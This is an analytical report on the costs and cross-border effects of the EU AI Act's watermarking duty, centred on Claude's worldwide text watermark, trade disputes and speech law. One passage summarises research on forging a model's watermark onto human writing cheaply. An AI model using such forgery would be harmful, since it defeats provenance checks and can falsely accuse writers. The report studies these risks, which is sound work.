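Watermarking text adds little to computing costs. Dathathri and colleagues found that a watermark slowed one of Google's Gemma models by less than 1% per token, which supports Anthropic's statement that the effect on speed is negligible. The model runs its whole network to calculate the probabilities for each token, and the watermark only adds some arithmetic at the end. If cost is proportional to time, a provider that spends €100 million a year on generating text would pay less than €1 million more.

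Watermarking text costs much more for a firm that rents its model. The firm can have a second model rewrite the text with a watermark, but it then pays to generate every answer twice. If both models cost the same to run, its computing bill roughly doubles, while the company that owns the model pays perhaps 1% extra. BSA, a trade association of software companies, overstates the problem when it argues in a joint industry letter that firms building on other companies' models cannot watermark text without access to the software that picks the tokens.

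The European Commission's Code acknowledges that the free detection service has "substantial operational costs", particularly when a company checks watermarks on its own servers. A text detector doesn't need to run the language model, so each check should be cheap. At a tenth of a cent each, a million checks a month would cost €1,000 a month, less than a day's work by one of the €400,000 engineers. The money probably goes on work other than the check itself, such as verifying that an applicant is a journalist, defending the service against people who probe it to learn the key, and issuing signed results.

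Testing also takes staff time. Running a detector on 50,000 cropped and compressed pictures costs little, but somebody has to design the test, judge the failures, write up the results, and repeat the work for each new model. Signatories must also train the staff concerned and keep a written description of how they carry out each measure.

Legal work is repeated along the supply chain. Anthropic tells firms that build on Claude to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products, so thousands of firms may end up paying lawyers to answer much the same question. The only estimate that comes close to this cost is from Frontier Economics, a consultancy working for DCMS, then the British government's digital department. Frontier noted that the EU's own assessment had no figure for the transparency duties, so it derived one from the cost of providing information about a high-risk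 system, £3,439. It assumed that ordinary transparency would cost 80% of that, or £2,751 per product, which is about 91 hours of skilled work.

Nobody measured those hours at a real company. Frontier Economics halved its figures for high-risk systems because AI firms already do some of the work, but it did not halve this one, which would have been £1,376 with the same discount. The estimate is also based on the Act as proposed in 2021, which required notices and deepfake labels but no machine-readable marks. It is a plausible estimate of the cost of putting a notice on a chatbot, but it is almost no use for estimating the cost of watermarking.

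### The survey of ChatGPT users

Lost customers could outweigh all other costs, as in the invented example of the consumer chatbot with a €40 million loss. The main evidence is an OpenAI survey that The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024. Almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The newspaper also reported that people worldwide favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one in another survey for the company, so people may well like detection in general but dislike it in the product they use themselves. *The Ghost in the Text*, a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, links the first survey to OpenAI's decision to shelve its text watermark in 2024.

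The survey's condition that a rival doesn't watermark its text no longer holds inside the EU, where every provider has the same duty. It fits Anthropic's position outside the EU fairly well, since Claude's text carries a watermark in Texas and ChatGPT's generally doesn't. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what the EU rule costs in Europe and a better one to what a company risks by going further than its competitors. Even for that purpose it is imprecise, because respondents who said they would use a chatbot "less" could have meant one question fewer a week.

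No company seems to have released usage figures since August 2026 that would show whether watermarks drive people away. If they do, Claude should have lost users to ChatGPT outside the EU, where only Claude marks text, but not inside it, where both do. Someone with access to traffic data could check this, although both companies have released new models in the same months, and those probably moved far more users than any watermark did. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, finds it strange that Google did something very similar years earlier without a comparable backlash. This hints that the mark itself may matter less than the publicity.

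### What officials and industry have estimated

The EU adopted the marking duty without a cost estimate for it. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost of complying with the proposed Act at €100 million to €500 million by 2025. This covered only high-risk systems, which the Commission assumed to be 5% to 15% of all AI applications, with compliance costing up to 4–5% of the investment in them. Firms with other systems "would not have to incur any costs". The summary also mentions duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes, so the Commission must have regarded these as practically free, which is reasonable for a one-line notice. Legislators added machine-readable marking later, during the negotiations, so the assessment did not cover its cost.

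By the time of the Omnibus, the European Commission admitted that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act cost businesses, but it expected its AI amendments to save €297 million to €433 million a year. Between half and three quarters of this came from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, which the Commission estimated would save 222,750 companies €1,000 each. Most of the rest came from delaying the high-risk rules, an estimate based on a survey with 44 responses. The total excludes any savings from the extra time for marking older systems, because the Commission had no evidence from which to calculate them. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided".

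Industry figures are larger, and they don't include the cost of marking either. The best known came from the Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank whose parent organisation, ITIF, receives money from technology companies. It calculated that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that had helped write the cost study behind the official assessment, replied that the Center had misused its numbers. CEPS was defending its own study, but both its objections were correct. The 17% was an upper bound for a system to which the high-risk rules applied, and the Center seemed to have multiplied it by all AI investment, including investment in the great majority of systems, which fall outside those rules. The Center also ignored the work that a careful company would do without any law, which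 CEPS calls the business-as-usual factor.

The business-as-usual factor applies to marking too. A company that was already signing its images in 2024 can't attribute the full cost of that work to Article 50.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, estimates that a firm with about 50 employees developing an AI-based product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards to comply with the high-risk rules (Digital Watch, *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*). A writing app that needs a notice and a watermark has much lighter obligations.

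The App Association, a trade group that has received much of its funding from Apple, surveyed small technology firms and reports that those in the EU and Britain lose an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year from delayed AI models and product launches. Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, writes that in the same research nearly 60% of the small European firms said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of the American ones. The European rules can explain at most the difference between these shares. The survey came out in October 2025, ten months before Article 50 applied, so hardly any of the loss can have come from marking AI-generated content.

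### Why small firms pay more

Suppose that building, testing and running the marks costs €2 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with €1 billion in revenue and 10% for one with €20 million, which could be the smaller company's entire profit. Real costs vary somewhat, because a firm with more products has more to mark. But in the Frontier Economics model, which assumes two products for a small firm and ten for a large one, the large firm pays only five times as much. The large company in the example above has fifty times the revenue of the small one.

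The European Commission's Code eases part of this burden for small firms. Most valuably, a small firm may rely on a supplier's marks, detector and test results, which can spare it most of the engineering. It can also reuse existing compliance documents, and if it adopts open-source tools, it only has to document what isn't public. It may scale its paperwork and staff training to its size, and any shared detector that signatories set up must be open to small firms.

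If all this cut the small firm's cost from €2 million to €200,000, the cost would be 1% of its revenue, still five times the large company's percentage. The firm would still have to mark its output. Most of the saving also depends on a cooperative supplier, which gives small firms another reason to rent models from a big developer that marks everything instead of downloading one and running it themselves.

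BSA argues that requiring several kinds of mark raises costs "without meaningfully improving user protection". This is unconvincing for images, because signed metadata and watermarks make up for each other's weaknesses. It is more convincing for a report in a Word document, because copying the words removes the metadata and rewriting them removes the watermark.

A small firm outside the EU can give up its European customers, an option that a firm based in the EU lacks. If only 5% of its €20 million revenue comes from the EU, that market brings in €1 million a year, and it would not make sense to spend €2 million to keep it. Article 50 can therefore cost such a firm no more than the profit it makes in the EU, but if the firm leaves, its European customers lose the product.

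### What other countries require

A company that left Europe would still meet marking rules elsewhere.

| Law | Applies from | Content | Machine-readable marks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | Text, images, audio, video | Required, including in free-form text | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio, video | Required | $5,000 per violation per day |
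| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Metadata required in files, watermarks encouraged | Set by other laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Generative AI output, including text | One way to comply | Up to 30 million won, under €20,000 |
| India, amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Realistic images, audio, video | Metadata or an identifier, where feasible | Loss of immunity for users' content |

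California's law overlaps most with Article 50. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it covers systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users, wherever those users live. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video and offer a free detector. The law goes further than the EU's rules in some respects. The hidden disclosure must name the provider and the system and give the time of creation, which the Code only encourages, and providers must give users the option of a visible label. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, though it is unclear how courts will count violations.

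Edwards describes the Californian law as requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, but this is a mistake.

China's rules cover text, including free-form text, but mainly through visible labels. A service that writes or chats like a person must put a notice in or around the text. If the user downloads a file, the provider must also write its name or code and a content number into the metadata. For a chat reply on a screen, the rules only encourage a watermark. Users can ask for output without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider then keeps a record for at least six months. These rules can't explain Anthropic's or OpenAI's text watermarks, because neither company offers its chatbot in mainland China. They matter more for Chinese developers such as Alibaba, which already have a labelling system at home and need to add a text watermark for Europe.

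South Korea's law applies to foreign companies if their AI affects Korean users. Companies may either label output visibly, or use a machine-readable mark and tell the user at least once that AI made the content. A chatbot can comply with a plain notice. The maximum fine is very small by European standards, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. India's rules exclude text that isn't part of a picture or video. The threat behind them matters chiefly to platforms, which can become liable for what their users post if they ignore the rules.

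Of the five, only the EU requires a hidden mark in free-form text. For images, audio and video it has plenty of company.

### A world without the EU rule

The cost due to the EU is what companies spend on compliance minus what they would have spent anyway. Without the Act, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not be marking text in December 2026. Google would still be marking it, but might not be preparing to connect its detector with other companies'.

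The next table divides the €2 million from the earlier example, again with invented figures. The large company has to comply with California's law, but the small one does not because it has fewer than a million monthly users. The small company sells only in the United States and Europe, and would not have marked anything by choice.

| € million a year | Total for either company | Large company would spend anyway | EU adds for the large company | EU adds for the small company |
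|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and detector for images, audio and video | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Watermark and detector for text | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Testing and documentation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Legal work | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **2.0** | **0.9** | **1.1** | **2.0** |

The EU is responsible for just over half of the large company's cost, or 0.11% of its revenue, and all of the small company's, or 10% of its revenue. If the large company had already been marking text, as Google was, the amount due to the EU would fall to €0.4 million. Splitting the costs differently would change these numbers, but in most cases the EU's share should still be highest for text and higher for companies too small for California's law to cover.

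Nearly all of the compliance cost is for having a marking system, which a provider with European customers needs even if it marks no one else's output. Marking an image for a customer elsewhere, such as a florist in Ohio, adds a tiny fraction of a cent in computing. A provider that marks only European output avoids that cost but has to pay for a way to switch marking on by region. The EU therefore does impose a cost on foreign providers, but most of it is the cost of selling in Europe. Marking output for customers elsewhere adds very little, unless it causes those customers to leave.

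### Costs that fall on users

Providers may raise prices for customers outside the EU to cover part of the cost. If the large company passed on its whole €1.1 million to ten million subscribers, each would pay 11 cents more a year. Anthropic has not announced a price increase for watermarks.

Users worry about harms that don't appear in any provider's accounts. Edwards reports a strong reaction from small businesses and online communities, who fear that a watermark will make their work look wholly AI-generated when they used Claude for only part of it. Some fiction writers fear for their reputations. The risk is greatest for people who ask for more than light proofreading, such as a novelist in Nairobi who has Claude smooth out a chapter or an engineer in São Paulo who has it translate a report from Portuguese into English.

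For now, few people could catch either of them, since a literary agent or a client would usually not qualify for access to Anthropic's text detector. But Anthropic lets anyone check a file's metadata. A chart that Claude merely converted could mislead the engineer's client, just as the converted photograph could mislead a picture editor.

Without the EU rule, these people would still face some suspicion. Companies such as Pangram sell software that looks for typical AI phrasing without needing a watermark or key, and it can flag text written without AI. A watermark should produce fewer false accusations, since a person writing alone matches the key only by chance. But a watermark is likely to be more convincing when one is found, and the novelist can't deny having used Claude on the chapter. Whether the EU rule makes writers like these worse off depends on which of the two tests their readers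 would otherwise have used, and on whether readers understand that a watermark shows that AI was involved, not that it was the author.

Edwards blames false assumptions about watermarks more on social norms than on Anthropic, and advises anyone whose reputation could not survive a Claude watermark to avoid using Claude even for part of a text. That is sound advice for a novelist with a choice of tools, but harder to follow for someone who depends on machine translation to work in English. Edwards worries more that platforms might one day treat marked content as deceptive or unlawful and filter it automatically. No major platform was doing so in early 2026, according to a British parliamentary briefing that Edwards cites.

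These losses would be rare but unevenly spread. If the engineer loses a €500 contract because a client misreads a mark, he or she loses as much as about 4,500 subscribers would pay in total under the 11-cent price increase.

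## The dispute over effects on people outside the EU

A Claude subscriber in Texas receives watermarked text because of a law that nobody in Texas could vote on. Critics have concluded from this that the EU is legislating for other countries, that it is causing costs there, and that it is responsible for those costs. The word "force" in the headline of Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) conflates these three claims. Each needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

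Whether the EU's AI Act requires Anthropic to mark output it generates for users in Texas depends on how a court would read Article 50(2). The Act requires this only on the broader of the two readings, under which the duty applies because Anthropic also sells in Europe.

Anthropic added its text watermark to comply with the AI Act, so any cost the watermark imposes on someone in Texas would probably not exist without the Act. But causing a cost does not necessarily make the EU responsible for it. If a city bans diesel vans and a delivery firm sells its whole fleet, the ban is one cause of late parcels in the next town. Most people there would still blame the firm if it could easily have kept some vans for them.

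On Daring Fireball, John Gruber calls the European rules absurd, but he writes that responsibility for imposing them on the whole world "falls on Anthropic", not the EU.

### Reaction outside the EU

Complaints spread quickly after Anthropic's announcement in August. In Pakistan, The News International's *Claude's invisible watermarks on AI-generated text spark users backlash* (2026) reported that users were unhappy. In Japan, クラウド Watch's *見えない透かし、消せない疑問 Claudeの透明性対応が波紋* (2026) described an outbreak of protest as a consequence of complying with regulation. Gruber quoted the writer Michael Lopp, who called Anthropic's strategy "aggressively writer-hostile" in a post titled "RIP Claude".

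Some people expected Anthropic to lose customers over the watermark. The headline of TechRadar's *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'* at one point quoted a prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers", and Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) reported a noticeable wave of cancellations. No usage figures have emerged to show how large it was. People who write for a living or post about software are more likely to complain in public than people who use Claude to plan meals, so the protests are a poor measure of what most users think.

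Much of the anger was about Anthropic's design. James Padolsey, a developer whom Gruber quotes, argues that marking at the model level exceeds the law's minimum and removes distinctions the law was meant to preserve, such as the one between writing and light editing. Edwards, by contrast, considers the watermark a good-faith effort that is reasonably effective and commercially practical.

### Rules without a vote

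Gmeiner (2026) makes the argument about democracy most fully, in a master's thesis from Vienna titled *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Gmeiner objects that when American firms apply the AI Act to their customers at home, the standards come from a foreign legislature and not from American democratic debate. The usual reply is that the EU sets conditions only for its own market, that no company has to sell there, and that those that do can treat their American customers differently.

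This reply is sound for a large provider, though Gmeiner expected otherwise. Her thesis, which covers events up to 1 June 2026, argues that providing one version worldwide is considerably cheaper than providing two, and that this applies very strongly to general-purpose AI offered over the internet. But four months after that date, OpenAI announced a text watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU only.

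The reply is weaker where a regional version is impractical. Suppose a small firm in Toronto earns 5% of its revenue in Europe and can't afford to build and maintain a switch that limits marking to European users. It can mark everyone's output or drop its European customers. That is an unpleasant choice for the firm, but its Canadian customers have no say in it. They can move to a service that doesn't mark text, but only as long as such services exist. If every developer came to the same conclusion as Anthropic, a Canadian who disliked watermarks could use only models run on their own computer.

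If the Court of Justice adopted the broader reading of Article 50(2), the reply would fail for large companies too, because a regional switch would be unlawful. The EU would then be using access to its market to set terms for sales in other markets. The Commission could have reduced this worry by stating in its Guidelines that a provider may limit marking to output with some foreseeable connection to the EU, but it has not done so for companies that sell in the EU.

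Some outsiders did influence the Code. Its drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers, most of them American. WITNESS, which is based in New York, commented on the drafts. So the companies that now apply the watermark had more say over it than the people who receive watermarked content.

Rules often affect people outside the jurisdiction that makes them. California's law may lead a company to put a hidden disclosure in a picture for a florist in Ohio, who has no vote in California. In June 2026 the US government allowed only Americans to access Anthropic's most powerful models, and the European Commission objected that such controls should not be discriminatory (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Europeans had no vote on that order either, and unlike Article 50, it was aimed at foreigners.

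It is more reasonable to expect a government to avoid effects abroad that its purpose does not need than to require foreigners' consent to every law that affects them, which would be unworkable. By that standard, marking a report bound for Munich is easy to defend, but marking a private conversation in Texas is harder to defend because it does almost nothing for anyone in Europe.

### The American complaint about trade

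Since 2025, the US government has repeatedly attacked European technology rules, mainly the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers competition.

American officials object to the DSA mainly because they believe it restricts speech. In August 2025 the State Department told its diplomats to lobby for the law's repeal or amendment, according to PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Remain a Flash Point in US Trade Talks* (2025). The same month President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered harmful to American companies. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, TechInformed reported. The USTR named SAP, DHL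 and the AI developer Mistral among those that might be affected, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States.

The complaint about the DMA is that its burdens and fines fall mostly on American firms. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who said in April 2026 that the US and EU were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". The Commission still fined Google €890 million in July, and the next day Trump announced an investigation, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported. The investigation would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of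 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices the US finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

Members of Congress had asked for an investigation of both the DMA and the DSA, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, welcomed the announcement and again singled out the DMA. It is unclear whether the investigation formally opened. In late October, Balbontin and Nagrath (2026) were still telling the USTR in *Comments of ITIF* that the EU's practices merited an investigation.

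In November 2026, USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). USTR (2026) based the proposal on excess capacity in manufacturing, not on digital rules.

Official complaints about the AI Act have been rarer. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code for general-purpose AI models, which is separate from the Code on marking and labelling. No official American complaint appears to target Article 50. One could still come, because the USTR was collecting material in October for its 2027 report on trade barriers. The technology trade association CCIA sent the USTR a list of digital barriers (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Submits List of Digital Trade Barriers for USTR's Annual Report*).

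ITIF makes the trade case against the AI Act. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act burdens American firms disproportionately, because they are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to Europe, and that the costs and possible fines could weaken them against China. She is right that American firms pay the most, but that is because they sell more. Article 50 binds Mistral in Paris and Alibaba in Hangzhou on the same terms as OpenAI. Even Nagrath describes the Act's rules for limited-risk systems, the category usually associated with Article 50, as light. Her argument would be much stronger if the AI Office fined American companies over their marks while ignoring Chinese developers that never signed the Code, but so far it has announced no fines against either.

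The Commission has not had to defend Article 50 against Washington, but it has responded to US objections to EU tech rules in general. RTÉ's *EU claims 'sovereign right' to regulate tech after Trump threat*, from August 2025, quotes the Commission's chief spokesperson claiming a sovereign right "to regulate economic activities on our territory". A colleague added that the DSA applies regardless of a company's nationality, and that the three latest decisions under it had concerned AliExpress, TikTok and Temu. The later fine on X, a US company, makes that list less persuasive, though the law still applies equally.

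The words "on our territory" justify requiring marks from anyone who sells in Europe, but they do not justify requiring them on text read in Texas. The Commission's best defence of the Act therefore works only if Article 50(2) has the narrower meaning.

### World trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory requirements for products, including marking and labelling. Such rules must not treat imports worse than domestic products or restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim. The agreement lists preventing deceptive practices as one such aim. The EU notified its 2021 proposal for the AI Act under this agreement, but the proposal did not yet require machine-readable marking.

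There seems to be no ruling on Article 50 under the agreement and no detailed published analysis. The agreement covers goods, so a challenger would first have to show that it applies. A phone with a built-in image generator is a good, but a chatbot that runs on a server in Virginia is more naturally a service, which falls under a different WTO agreement with its own tests.

Article 50(2) seems fairly safe from challenge under WTO rules on goods. It does not distinguish by origin, it aims to prevent deception, and it takes technical feasibility and cost into account. The most likely objection is that the Code's two layers of marks are more than necessary, but the Code is voluntary. The broader reading would add the objection that the EU could protect its residents with a rule limited to output that reaches them. However, WTO law deals mainly with access to the EU's market, and a Californian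 company's sale to a Texan is not trade with the EU.

The US is also unlikely to bring such a case. It has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing. Section 301 also lets the US act without waiting for an outside ruling.

### Speech and privacy

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, restrains only American public authorities. Neither the EU nor Anthropic is one, so an American who shares Gruber's objection to the watermark and sued either of them under the First Amendment would almost certainly lose before a court considered the watermark.

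Gmeiner says this gap exists because companies voluntarily extend the EU rules to Americans. Their choice matters less than she suggests. If the broader reading of Article 50(2) made the marks compulsory in Texas, the First Amendment would still not restrain the compulsion, because it would come from a foreign government.

The First Amendment would apply if Congress copied the rule. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. The Court stressed the limits of *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). Gmeiner concludes that an American version of the chatbot notice would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

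She does not analyse watermarks, which are harder to classify. The government's case is helped by the fact that a watermark conveys factual information, namely that a model chose many of the words. But it does so by influencing which words appear, often in private text that isn't advertising, so a court might refuse to treat it as an ordinary commercial disclosure. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a Californian law on election deepfakes, including a rule that a parody video carry a visible label at least as large as its largest text. A hidden mark would be easier to defend because it takes up no space on the screen.

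The First Amendment could give American courts a further reason not to help the EU collect a fine. In 2001 a federal judge in California held that it barred enforcement of a French order requiring Yahoo to block French users' access to auctions of Nazi objects. An appeals court ended the case in 2006 without deciding that question. A company with most of its assets in California might make the same argument, but the argument would not protect its revenue in Europe.

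Consumer protection law applies directly to companies. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen American technology companies that they might break the law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy foreign governments. He mentioned companies that apply one policy everywhere to simplify compliance. His letters concerned the DSA and British laws, not the AI Act. A case against Anthropic on this basis would be difficult because the company announced the watermark publicly and says it doesn't identify anyone.

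The privacy objection is narrower than the objection about speech. A mark can still reveal that someone used Claude, and a ghostwriter may have promised a client to keep that secret. Law enforcement agencies are among the groups that may apply to use Anthropic's detector.

### Content that crosses borders

Defenders of worldwide marking reply that marks on European output alone would defeat the purpose, because text and pictures made elsewhere circulate in Europe.

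Suppose that readers in Ireland come across 1,000 long AI-written articles in English, 800 of them generated outside the EU. Regional marking leaves those 800 unmarked. Now suppose that all the large providers mark everything, but 300 of the 800 articles come from models without a watermark and editing destroys the mark in another 200. Worldwide marking then makes the other 300 detectable, a substantial gain even though most of the foreign articles remain undetectable by watermark.

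The Guidelines give a reason not to treat this as decisive. The Commission limits the duties of providers outside the EU market when European use is unforeseeable, and so accepts that some unmarked content will reach the EU. It has reason to be stricter with deployers such as the Kansas car dealer, because the dealer knows what the video shows and that anyone can watch it, whereas the maker of the video generator may know neither.

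The circulation argument is also too broad. Nearly anything on the internet can reach Europe, so the same reasoning would let the EU regulate almost everything that anyone publishes. A foreseeability test would keep much of the benefit by requiring providers, whether or not they sell in the EU, to mark only content they can foresee reaching people there. A provider would mark a report for an employer with a Munich office or text for an app with Spanish users, but would not need to mark a Texan's diary.

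### Gains for people who had no say

People outside the EU may also benefit from marks that their own governments did not require. They already benefit from marks on images, because anyone in Nairobi, for example, can now use Google's detector to check whether a picture carries Google's watermark. The EU is only partly responsible for this benefit, since Google developed the watermark before Article 50 applied.

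Marking text has shown much less benefit outside the EU. Anthropic marks text worldwide but limits access to its detector to selected groups. These include media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, with no location specified, but the only civil society organisations listed are "EU civil society groups". A human rights organisation in Nairobi that is neither a fact-checker nor a research body may therefore receive marked text every day but have no right to check it with the detector.

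Edwards expects watermarks to remain effective in ordinary consumer and commercial use, because most people won't bother with removal tools. But she doubts the value of labelling duties in general, because unscrupulous people evade them, and compares them to the failed attempts to make senders label spam. No published study appears to have measured whether people outside the EU have been deceived less often since August. The experiments on visible labels are no substitute, because readers learn nothing from a hidden watermark until someone checks it.

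Watermarks could also harm people outside the EU. United Nations University describes research from ETH Zurich in which attackers spent under $50 querying a model to learn to imitate its watermark, then forged the watermark on human writing with more than 80% success. The researchers attacked earlier watermarking schemes, not Claude's. If the attack worked on a deployed watermark, a journalist in Manila could face false evidence that a machine wrote her article, and she might not have access to the detector.

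Companies may benefit more reliably than their users. Axios reported that a watermark can help a company defend itself in court, presumably by showing, for example, that a disputed text did not come from its model. However, a missing watermark is only weak evidence that the text came from elsewhere.

### Responsibility for the costs

A fair way to assign responsibility for a cost is to ask who could have avoided it and how much that would have cost them. The table applies this test to five cases. The second column is based on the narrower reading of Article 50(2).

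| Case | Does EU law require it? | Would it happen without the EU rule? | Mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's watermark on a private chat in Texas | No | Probably not | Anthropic |
| A watermark on a report written in Ohio for a Munich office | Yes | Probably not | The EU |
| A watermark on text for Canadians from a small firm that can't afford a regional switch | No | Probably not | The EU and the firm |
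| A hidden mark on a picture that a large generator makes for a florist in Ohio | No | Probably, because of California's law and earlier practice | The company and California |
| A label on the Kansas dealer's public deepfake | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Probably not | The EU |

Anthropic is mainly responsible in the Texan's case because OpenAI has shown that a large company can separate its users by region if it accepts some legal risk. But the EU created that risk. Its legislators wrote a rule about "the outputs of the AI system" with no territorial limit and based fines on worldwide turnover. They could foresee that a cautious company would mark everything, since Bradford had described the Brussels effect years earlier. The Commission can still easily reduce the pressure by approving regional marking in its Guidelines. If it declines, the EU will bear more of the responsibility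 for the Texan's watermark.

Gruber asks what would happen if another major market banned secret watermarks in text. Anthropic would then have to watermark by region, however imperfectly, or leave one of the two markets.
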